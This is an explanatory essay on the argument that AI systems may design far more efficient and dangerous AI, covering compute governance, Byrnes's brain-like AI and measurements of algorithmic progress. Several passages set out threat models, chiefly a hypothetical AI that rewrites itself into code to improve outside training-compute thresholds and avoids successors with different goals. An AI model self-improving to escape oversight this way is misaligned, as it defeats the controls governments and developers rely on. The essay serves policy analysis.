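# The risk that AI systems will design more efficient and more dangerous AI

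## What the argument says

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, argue that AI will become better than people at designing AI, and that its designs will need much less computing power than today's. They consider this dangerous. Only a few companies can now afford to build the strongest models, and many plans for governing AI depend on that. A design that did the same work on a small fraction of the hardware would undermine those plans, and people might understand it less well than they understand current models. These researchers conclude, unusually for a technical field, that some work on making AI more efficient should be held back, or at least not published.

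### How developers build a model today

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight, and a leading model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. The architecture is the plan that determines which units connect and how. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017. Its main feature is attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is processing.

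A new language model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and has it guess each next word. After every batch of guesses, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make those guesses a little less wrong. The remaining error is called the pretraining loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The computing for a leading model costs about $500 million.

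Developers then post-train the model, first on chosen examples and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers can do this on a large scale in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. This training has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models need extra computing power during training and each time someone uses them.

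Engineers write only the learning algorithm, which is fairly short. During training, the model's weights come to encode a learned algorithm, the procedure the finished model uses to add two numbers or plan a piece of software. Nobody can simply read this procedure off the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work it out after training.

The size of a training run is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip that manages roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need some 16,000 years to do the same work. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI describes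 AI progress as "dominated by scale". The approach is called "brute force" because developers keep enlarging a method that gives better results when it is enlarged. The label is a little unfair, since the method itself has improved too.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training is therefore the stage for a government to watch if it wants to restrain AI, because it requires a building full of chips, which inspectors can find.

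### What efficiency means, and why it is dual-use

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability. GPT-5 is more efficient than GPT-4.5 because it does better on a range of tests and OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest, is a simple example of the idea. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a small language model, starting from the smallest version of GPT-2 (a 2019 model), until its loss on a fixed body of web text falls to 3.28. The fastest time wins. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain on the same hardware. They changed the network's layout, the training schedule, the low-level code that runs on the chips, and the optimizer, which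 is the rule that sets how far to move each weight. Some of these changes only keep the chips busier, so the number of operations has fallen by less than 31-fold.

The cost of training has also fallen. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), has since trained a higher-scoring model for about $73, although better chips account for part of the 600-fold drop.

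A gain in efficiency improves the best models and also reduces the compute others need to build capable ones. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for any given capability tenfold. A company with 10²⁶ FLOP available can now build a model that would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP, and a group with a tenth of the company's compute can build what only the company could build before.

A technology is dual-use when it serves both harmless and harmful ends. AI models are dual-use because a system that writes working code can also help to write malware. A training method is dual-use more broadly, because it isn't tied to any subject. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, a new optimizer that developers have since used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two frontier-scale Chinese models. Muon reduces the compute needed for training whether the model will read X-rays or look for holes in a bank's software.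 Developers can't build refusals into an optimizer, although they can train a model to refuse some requests. Other training methods may not work as well on large models, since METR warns that gains on a tiny model may not carry over to models with hundreds of times as many weights.

### The five premises

Writers put the argument in different ways, and some use only part of it. Set out in full, it has five premises:

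1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Designs much more efficient than today's exist.
3. AI would find them sooner than people would.
4. Such designs would be more dangerous than today's, because more actors could build them, because rules based on compute would miss them, or because people would understand them less.
5. Nobody can recall a method after its publication.

Conclusion: governments or researchers should limit research on more efficient designs, or limit its publication.

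"AI research" in premise 1 means a laboratory's daily work of proposing a change to a model, running the experiment and judging whether the result is real. Four of the 77 speedrun records already credit an AI agent alongside a person. Evidence of how much of the whole job agents can do has to come from experiments that give them research tasks and from laboratories' reports about their own work.

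Premise 2 is hard to test because it concerns designs that have not yet been found. Its defenders point to the pace of past improvement and to the human brain, which does a great deal on very little power. Some also propose a specific route, as in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023), in which a hypothetical AI reads its own network, rewrites its learned algorithms as ordinary code and improves them without retraining. The evidence for the premise is partly theoretical work on the limits of how efficiently a machine can learn and partly extrapolation from measured trends.

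The usual reason to expect AI to do research faster than people, premise 3, is that a company can run many copies of it. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive the biggest innovations today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Each generation of AI could help design the next on the same hardware, in what researchers call a software feedback loop. The strongest objection, which Davidson also raises, is that research needs compute for experiments, and running more copies does not add chips. More efficient software would ease that shortage, so the efficiency gains the loop produces would also help drive it. Measurements of past progress and models of how research effort turns into results help researchers judge whether the loop would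 speed up or die out.

Premise 4 contains three reasons, any one of which would be enough. Who could build such systems is a matter for policy analysis, because cheaper training helps the largest companies as well as small groups.

Limits on training compute become less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²². The paper assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without approval. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly fall as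 high as 60-fold. At that rate, the same drop would take less than fourteen months.

People now follow what reasoning models do partly by reading the steps the models write out. Transformer raises the concern that AI systems designing their own successors would move toward machine-optimized code or new languages that people could not follow. Studies that compare how well researchers can interpret different designs are directly relevant to this concern.

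Premise 5 rests on how little information an algorithmic advance contains. A developer can shut down an online service but cannot retrieve weights that strangers have downloaded. Those weights are at least bulky, at about a terabyte for the top open models by Barnett's figure, while an optimizer fits on a page. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as merely "difficult". The best test is to look at past cases where researchers withheld or published a result and see whether others got there anyway.

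The conclusion could support a rule against publishing the research or a rule against doing it. Scher and colleagues want their treaty to ban the research itself, since a company could go on using its discoveries under a ban on publication alone. The premises give some reason to doubt that either rule would work. Barnett points out that restrictions aimed at human researchers become far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves, which is the same ability that makes the danger urgent.

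### The modest version and the strong version

How much is "much more efficient"? Two people can both accept the argument and have very different futures in mind.

In the modest version of the argument, AI keeps developing roughly as it has, and steady gains gradually weaken the existing safeguards. Scher and colleagues describe a "fast grind" of threefold improvement a year, with occasional jumps. By an estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Regulators would have to monitor smaller clusters of chips each year to keep the same control over what people can build. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which may be impossible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable in any case. Officials can see the steady gains coming and lower their thresholds, but a jump may give them very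 little warning. In this version, AI systems that do research would speed up work that people were already doing.

The strong version of the argument is about a different kind of AI from large language models. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) perhaps states it most fully. Byrnes argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that somebody will eventually discover, and offers the human brain as evidence that one exists. The brain's design must be simple enough to fit in our rather small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet that design, without changing, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes guesses that an AI built on the same principles could learn to human level on about one gaming graphics card, training included, with a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. At a steady threefold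 gain each year, a thousandfold cut would take a little over six years. Byrnes expects the change to be sudden, with between zero and 30 person-years of work separating a system that looks mildly impressive from one that far outstrips people. Tens of thousands of actors could then build it, and knowing the location of every large data center would help only marginally.

Byrnes expects people playing with toy models, rather than AI agents, to discover this design. He thinks language models will be a helpful research tool, as software libraries and search engines have been. The strong version therefore does not need premises 1 and 3, because a human discovery is dangerous enough if premise 2 is true in its radical form.

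Other writers take the possibility of a new paradigm seriously but describe it differently. Barnett lists it among the ways to lose control of AI, but calls it "more speculative" than ordinary progress. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives at least a 25% chance that an advance as big as deep learning or the language model arrives within three to five years, and he expects the search to speed up as AI systems join it. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, which they have now done. The result is a compute overhang, meaning that a new method could put the hardware already in place to much more powerful use. Alexander still thinks a new paradigm would most likely take over where language models stall and continue progress at the same rate, rather than produce a sudden leap on one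 graphics card.

Researchers can check the modest version against measurements year by year. Trends in the efficiency of language models are much less useful for testing the strong version, because Byrnes regards today's curves of compute against performance as irrelevant to a different learning algorithm. Researchers therefore have to judge the strong version by theory, comparisons with the brain, and the record of sudden breakthroughs in other fields.

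The two versions also lead to different policies. If gains are steady, lower thresholds and better tracking of chips would delay the danger. If a design can be trained on a gaming card, almost the only thing left to restrict is the research itself. Byrnes disagrees with the argument's conclusion on this point. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who tinker with toy models and post the results online that discussing it is a waste of time.

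## Theoretical arguments that far more efficient designs exist

Nobody has built a system that matches a frontier model on a thousandth of the compute, so the case for premise 2 must start from theory. One argument is that the procedures inside today's networks would run far more efficiently as ordinary code. Another is that engineers could copy the way the human brain learns, using a small fraction of the compute that training takes now.

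Training uses a learning algorithm to produce a learned one. The argument from code concerns replacing learned algorithms with designed ones, which somebody wrote on purpose, like the program in a pocket calculator. The argument from the brain concerns replacing the learning algorithm with a better one. An objection that defeats one argument therefore may not apply to the other.

### An AI that rewrites itself as code

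*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument from code. It appeared just after OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain the workings of GPT-2. It describes a hypothetical later AI, better than people at most things, that does the same kind of research on itself. The AI works out what each part of its network computes and replaces that part with code that does the same thing. Then it improves the code as a programmer would, and repeats the process. The author guesses that the initial decoding could take a couple of years of research. After that, the AI would need only "its weights, pen and paper".

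Other routes to rapid self-improvement are slower. An AI that designs better chips has to wait for a factory to produce them, and one that designs a better architecture needs a new training run. The self-rewriting AI in this scenario never trains again, so a threshold based on training compute would not capture its improvements. An AI might also be reluctant to train a successor because the successor could have different goals, and this AI would avoid that problem.

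The author lists eight assumptions. Five of them concern whether the process would work at all:

- Someone can turn a trained network into explicit algorithms.
- Explicit algorithms are easier to reason about than raw weights.
- Self-improvement of this kind can feed on itself, with each gain leading to a larger one.
- Intelligence can go much further than deep learning alone will take it.
- Near-future hardware would run the extracted algorithms efficiently enough.

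The other three concern danger. The AI's abilities would outgrow the good behavior its developers had trained into it. Decoding one mind might teach people little about how to make AI safe, and powerful AI would be widespread before anyone had solved interpretability or alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The author does not assume the whole network must become readable, since the AI could leave some parts alone and edit the rest.

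The author calls the hardware assumption "maybe my shakiest", with good reason. AI chips are built to multiply large grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. An ordinary processor, which is better at running programs with many branches, performs perhaps a hundredth as many operations a second. A rewritten program that needed only a fiftieth as many operations could therefore still run slower on an ordinary processor than the original network does on an AI chip.

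The proposed remedy is a complete ban on AI systems studying themselves. Under it, no laboratory would let an AI look at its own weights, and intelligent machines would not automate interpretability, although people could still use narrow tools for it. Developers would also teach the AI that studying itself is dangerous, because it might otherwise do so with good intentions.

The ban has an obvious gap, because an AI could instead study a copy of itself or last year's version, which would contain much the same algorithms. In OpenAI's experiment, one model studied another. A rule broad enough to close this gap would also stop researchers from using AI to look for hidden goals in other AI. The author would like enough interpretability to catch deceit and too little to rewrite the AI, but gives no way of finding that level. For now, the author considers automated interpretability a good thing.

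### How a trained network adds two numbers

A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows how to turn what networks do into an algorithm. The author replied with an example from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small transformer to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 makes 2. The network's task was equivalent to adding on a 113-hour clock, but seven hours are enough to show the method they found inside it.

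The network places each number on a circle. With seven hours, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4.

To add the numbers, it has to add the angles, which it does by multiplying wave values according to two rules from school trigonometry:

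cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The first rule gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives 0.87 + 0.09, which is about 0.97 if the terms aren't rounded before adding. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at 102.9 degrees, exactly two steps around the circle.

The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from that point. The right answer scores 1, while the neighboring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62. On a 113-hour clock, the neighbors would score above 0.998. To separate the right answer more clearly from its neighbors, the network repeats the calculation with faster waves, which go around the circle two or three times while the slow wave goes around once, and adds up the scores.

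| Possible answer | Slow wave | Double speed | Triple speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

All the waves peak together at the right answer and cancel out everywhere else. The real network used a handful of frequencies for its 113 hours.

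A programmer would write `(a + b) % 7`, which is exact and takes a processor only a few instructions. The network uses roughly 200,000 weights, so for this one task the designed algorithm takes tens of thousands of times less computation than the learned one.

The author argues that training, like evolution, can only reach designs through a series of small, useful steps. Steel bones would be stronger, but animals don't have them because no such series leads from bone to steel. An engineer can simply choose to use steel, and a designer could likewise write algorithms that no training run would produce.

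This example proves less than it seems to, because the short line of code came from knowing in advance that the task was modular addition, for which a program already existed, and not from decoding the waves. Nobody has a specification for "write a good poem" or "notice that this patient looks unwell". An AI reading its own weights would have to work out what task such a part of them performed, and even then there might be no shorter method.

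### How much of thinking would fit into code

The same commenter, who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades, accepted the point about arithmetic but denied that it generalizes. The commenter argued that there is nothing further to learn in arithmetic, while perception and planning depend on an enormous number of associations, which networks are good at.

When people plan how to solve a new problem, they probably use a kind of tree search, in which they imagine a step, imagine what might follow, and go further down the branches that look promising. A programmer can write the search itself in a few lines, but its power comes from good guesses about which branches are promising, and large trained networks supply those guesses. The commenter thought that networks already did this about as efficiently as possible, and that it takes a lot of computation because the problem is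 hard.

If code could take over a share *s* of a model's work using almost no compute, the total compute would fall by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Replacing a fifth of the work would reduce compute by a factor of only 1.25. A tenfold saving would require code to replace nine tenths of the work, and a thousandfold saving would require 99.9%. If arithmetic is 1% of what the model does, then doing it with tens of thousands of times less compute reduces the total by only about 1%. Language models can already use a calculator or run a short program, but they still need their large networks for everything else.

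The author answered that people have barely explored designed algorithms for such tasks, and asked how anyone could be sure that nothing better than a neural network exists. Nobody can be sure, but the author also conceded that nothing hard-coded came close even to GPT-2. That is fairly strong evidence about the limits of what people can design, but weaker evidence about what a much cleverer AI could design.

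The author also suggested a general method. Because a network is a mathematical function, one could write it out as a formula and drop the terms that matter least. But the formula could be very long. A formula with 1,000 inputs has about 167 million possible terms that multiply three inputs together, and a language model has far more inputs.

The commenter also replied that fixed code doesn't learn, so converting a network into code might make it faster but destroy its ability to improve with experience. The author answered that the proposal concerned only the learned algorithm, and that better learning algorithms might exist too. That is true, but it is a different argument. An AI that had turned itself into fixed code would still need to learn new facts about the world or write each one into its program.

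### Why a readable learner becomes unreadable

*Glass box learners want to be black box*, an essay that its author labels as intuitive speculation, argues that even if someone wrote a short, clear program for intelligence, it would not stay clear for long. A commenter on the essay asked whether the source code would contain the fact that tires are usually black. If it does, it must also contain millions of other such facts, and nobody will be able to read it. If it doesn't, the program has to learn about tires, and what it learns will accumulate outside the source code. GPT-3 was already like this, with a short learning algorithm and unreadable weights.

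The essay supports this with a theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg proved that a program able to learn every predictable sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. For any prediction program, one can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program gets every term wrong. The recipe for this sequence is only slightly longer than the program, because it is the program plus an instruction to reverse the answer. Every prediction program therefore fails on some sequence that is about as simple as itself.

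Another of the essay's reasons comes from data compression. A program compresses a file by removing its patterns and repeats, and once they are all gone, what remains looks like random noise. If learning is a kind of compression, then the better a system has learned, the more its contents will look like noise to anyone without the right machine to run them. The essay also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which proves that some problems have no fastest program, because a faster one always exists. A commenter pointed out that the speedup in those problems comes from replacing long calculations with tables of facts that no general method could work out. Such problems are contrived, and perhaps nothing in ordinary intelligence resembles them.

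None of this shows that efficient designs are impossible, and the essay's author thinks that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists. The problem is with the idea that an AI could convert itself into tidy code and then improve the code easily because it is tidy. Either most of the AI's knowledge would stay in a form that is hard to read, or the tidy program would return to that form as it learned. People would be no better off, since they could understand a short starting program well and still not know what the finished system would do.

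### The brain as proof of possibility

Most of these replies don't apply to Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, because a brain does see, plan and keep learning. His argument requires only that someone find the method by which brains learn, not that anyone decode a trained network.

Byrnes's argument rests mainly on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with some six layers of cells. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings and learns to handle vision, language, movement and science, depending on its inputs. A uniform cortex suggests that researchers may need to discover only a few mechanisms, rather than the thousands they would face if every ability had its own. Dozens of theories disagree about what the six layers do. Researchers could turn a correct and complete theory into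 a program that did what the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that something important about learning remains undiscovered.

Byrnes also points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, without a research project or a new kind of brain. Economists tend to expect that people will have to adapt AI to each new job, while many AI researchers expect AI to do the adapting. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would make the adapting unnecessary, since it would learn the job as a person does.

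Language is another example. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language invented one together. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start producing it, because its skill comes mostly from imitating what people have written. Imitation gives a model useful abilities quickly, but Byrnes thinks it stops helping near the limits of what people already know.

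Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes at length, thinks that the brain looks far more complicated than a language model. Byrnes answers that nobody building an AI needs to copy much of that complexity, such as the circuit that specifies which muscles to contract in order to vomit. Greenblatt's better point is that even a simple method can take a long time to find. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but the field still needed many years to discover it.

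Other readers doubt that there is a missing method to find. One of them noted that several architectures unlike the transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, match it without clearly beating it. That would make sense if they had all reached the same limit and most further gains had to come from scale. The same reader cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI and thinks that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. If Millidge is right, the brain's advantage doesn't come from an unknown learning rule. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but that alone doesn't tell us which part of the brain is responsible.

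### How little compute Byrnes expects

The estimate of a thousandth of 2022's training compute comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, because Byrnes takes GPT-4's training run, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the benchmark. Grok 4 took 25,000 times as much as that estimate. Byrnes says a single gaming card might be enough, but acknowledges that it could need many months. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to finish in a couple of weeks. This roughly matches the estimate, since ten H100s running at full capacity for two weeks perform about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would need approval under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, but inspectors would have to find ten chips to enforce this.

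Byrnes gives this as a guess, based on his views about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the post. Another estimate in the comments puts the computing that a human brain does in a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Spread over thirty years, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, less than one H100 can perform. That much computing would cost about $200,000 at 2025 prices and perhaps $30,000 five years later. The estimate is fifteen times Byrnes's, but still about 1,700 times lower than the figure for Grok 4. Even the higher estimate, if correct, would make most rules based on compute ineffective.

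Still, one lifetime may be the wrong thing to count, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. One commenter asked why the estimate should be so much closer to one lifetime than to that whole history. The usual answer is that evolution searched very wastefully and that engineers can take shortcuts. That may be right, but the brain proves only that the finished learner can be trained with little compute, and it is little evidence of how much work it takes to find its design.

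Memory is a more concrete problem. A brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. At one byte each, these would fill 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes. Even on the generous assumptions of a hundredth as many connections and two bits for each, one commenter arrived at 250 gigabytes. A network of that size wouldn't fit on one gaming card, but it would fit on Byrnes's ten H100s, which hold about 800 gigabytes in total.

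Today's models use so much more compute than a brain that an enormous saving would be possible even if AI could never become much more efficient than a brain. This weakens the objection to premise 2, raised by some readers, that the brain may already be close to the physical limit of efficiency. A stronger objection is that the brain's efficiency comes from its hardware. Brain cells store information where they process it, and long-range connections link distant regions in a few steps, whereas a graphics chip spends much of its time fetching numbers from memory. One commenter, relying on an unchecked chatbot calculation, thought that matching the brain on this measure would take 5,000 modern chips.

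Byrnes replies that graphics chips would do the job after some work on the software, though they are not ideal for it. People originally made them for drawing pictures and now run all kinds of AI on them. He also thinks AI could go well beyond the human level. An artificial brain could have more neurons, run faster, and make copies of itself that pool what they have learned.

### Why the change might be sudden

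Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a rough formula for how fast an AI improves:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving it further

People who expect language models to take off usually think that improving AI is hard and getting harder, but that AI systems doing the research will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks improving AI will become far easier once someone finds the right method, so ordinary human effort will be enough. He expects the new AI to take between zero and two years to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people, and would not rule out this happening in a single training run.

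Byrnes's main reason is that a brain-like AI would not learn by imitating people. A language model becomes useful early because it can repeat what people know, but a brain-like AI has to work everything out itself. Until it can do that well, it will look worse than existing chatbots. Byrnes thinks the hard part will be over by the time it impresses anyone. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, and going well past that level took little more.

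Greenblatt drew a different lesson from AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best, while the total compute used a little less than tripled. But after adjusting for the ways a single run overstates the speed of progress, he estimated that getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

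How long it would take to scale up compute by 30 to 300 times depends on how much compute the new method uses when it first works. If it first works only on the world's largest cluster, building one 30 to 300 times larger would take between two and three and a half years at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports. If it first works on ten chips, data centers already have the extra compute, and the scale-up could happen within weeks. Greenblatt expects the method to need the large cluster at first, because early versions of a technology are usually poor and wasteful, and because developers would mix an early version with imitation to get results sooner. Byrnes expects it to work first on ten chips. He thinks that adding imitation would hold the method back, and that researchers will make it run fast while it is still a toy version because nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment.

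The two also disagree about what could slow progress down. Byrnes argues that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive things but keeps it from improving rapidly, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. He adds that engineers who got stuck could look for the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. A commenter suggested that the bottleneck might be the need to find twenty separate tricks. The commenter reasoned that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain must consist of many improvements that helped on their own. Another commenter replied with an analogy to steam engines. Engineers arrived at the modern steam engine through a long series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. I doubt either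 side can settle this without knowing how the cortex works.

Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that a milder surprise, a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress, comes before AI can do all AI research by itself. These are one person's judgments, but they show that much of the disagreement is about speed, since Greenblatt accepts that much better methods exist.

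In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes says it is somewhat misleading, even for language models, to think, as many people do, that AI improves through a long series of small algorithmic gains. To the extent that this is true, he thinks it is because language models rely so heavily on data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes argues that a far better method may exist even though no one has found it, despite the money at stake. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented years before they did. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that a problem can stay open for a long time and still have an elegant solution.

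Another objection is that existing models will find the new learning method before people do. Byrnes disagrees, and isn't sure he cares, because the dangerous period begins after the discovery, whoever makes it. In early 2026 he still thought that language models cannot keep building new concepts on top of new concepts, the way people have for thousands of years, though he had stopped saying they would plateau.

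Who first discovers a far more efficient design matters a great deal for deciding what to restrict. People working on toy models may make the discovery without warning, and there may be nobody in particular to regulate. If large AI systems make it, they will probably do so inside a company that governments already know about, on hardware that governments can find.

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects the large laboratories to be involved in either case. They have little reason to bet on a new method while scaling still works. If scaling stalled, he thinks, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and one of these would become the dominant method. He bases his timing on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time has an even chance of lasting as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so his median estimate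 for the next advance of that size is nine more years. The same rule gives his one-in-four chance of an advance within three years, since three years is a third of the elapsed time. Byrnes's guess for brain-like AI, made in 2025, was 5 to 25 years. Both estimates rest on little more than a few past dates and a sense of how the research is going.

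## Measurements of algorithmic progress and models of its acceleration

There is much more data on ordinary progress in language models than on past paradigm shifts. Developers have published the size, training data and test scores of hundreds of models, and researchers have used these to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. Their estimates range from about threefold to about 60-fold a year. A tenfold saving takes a little over two years at the lowest rate and less than seven months at the highest. This difference matters for compute thresholds and for the software feedback loop.

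### Fitting a curve to past models

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to reproduce an old result with a newer method and compare the compute used. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute in 2019. Such comparisons are rare for language models, because developers usually adopt better methods and add compute at the same time. Researchers instead fit a curve that relates performance to compute and date, then use it to estimate how much less compute would have given the same performance a year later.

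Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size and its training data:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of words or pieces of words in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, at rates that depend on the constants A, B, α and β.

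Ho and colleagues then added the date, assuming that a year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset by fixed percentages. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two effects multiply. If a year's progress made each weight as useful as 1.5 old ones and each word as useful as 1.8, a developer could reach the old loss with 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times less compute.

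The total in that example matches their estimate, based on about 231 models, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over the whole period, growth in compute improved performance more than better methods did.

The estimate is based on what developers chose to do, which can bias it in either direction. If the groups with the most compute also had the best methods, the fit would attribute some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress would be too low. If groups with little compute worked hardest on clever methods, the estimate would be too high. The formula also assumes a steady yearly improvement that is the same for small and large models. Later experiments cast doubt on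 that assumption.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly later developers match a capability that somebody has already reached. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. Scher grouped recent models by their scores on tests of ability and estimated how fast the training compute needed for each level had fallen. The median estimate was 16-fold a year and the highest was 60-fold, whereas the treaty proposal that Scher led assumed a threefold yearly fall. For the following year, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

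Much of the gap between this result and the 2.7-fold estimate arises because this result holds a test score fixed, while Ho and colleagues held pretraining loss fixed. Their figure therefore excludes the effects of post-training, which influences test scores and improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. Small models can also improve by training on the output of larger models, whose own training compute isn't counted in the small models' totals.

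Some of the extra progress may not be real. Readers of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training, and that developers increasingly tune models for popular tests. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer. Scher replied that reasoning is a real advance, just as the transformer was. But a reasoning model may reach a score with less training compute because it uses more compute for each answer, which partly shifts the cost from the developer to the user.

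Ho revisited the question in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and concluded that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. He also found that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. He suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misnomer. If he is right, part of premise 5 looks weaker, because a carefully cleaned dataset is far bulkier than an optimizer and its owner can keep it private.

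*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates near the low end: the halving every eight months, a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the threefold figure describes the cost of using models, while the eight-month figure describes the compute needed to train them.

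### The cost of using a model

The cost of training affects who can build a model, while the cost of running it affects how many copies a company can use, and so how much research its AI could do. Some improvements reduce both costs, but by different amounts. Developers usually get the best results by increasing a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, so a method that allows a model a tenth the size also allows a tenth of the data. Each use of the model then costs a tenth as much, and training costs a hundredth as much. Other techniques, such as storing each weight with fewer digits after training, reduce only the cost of running the model.

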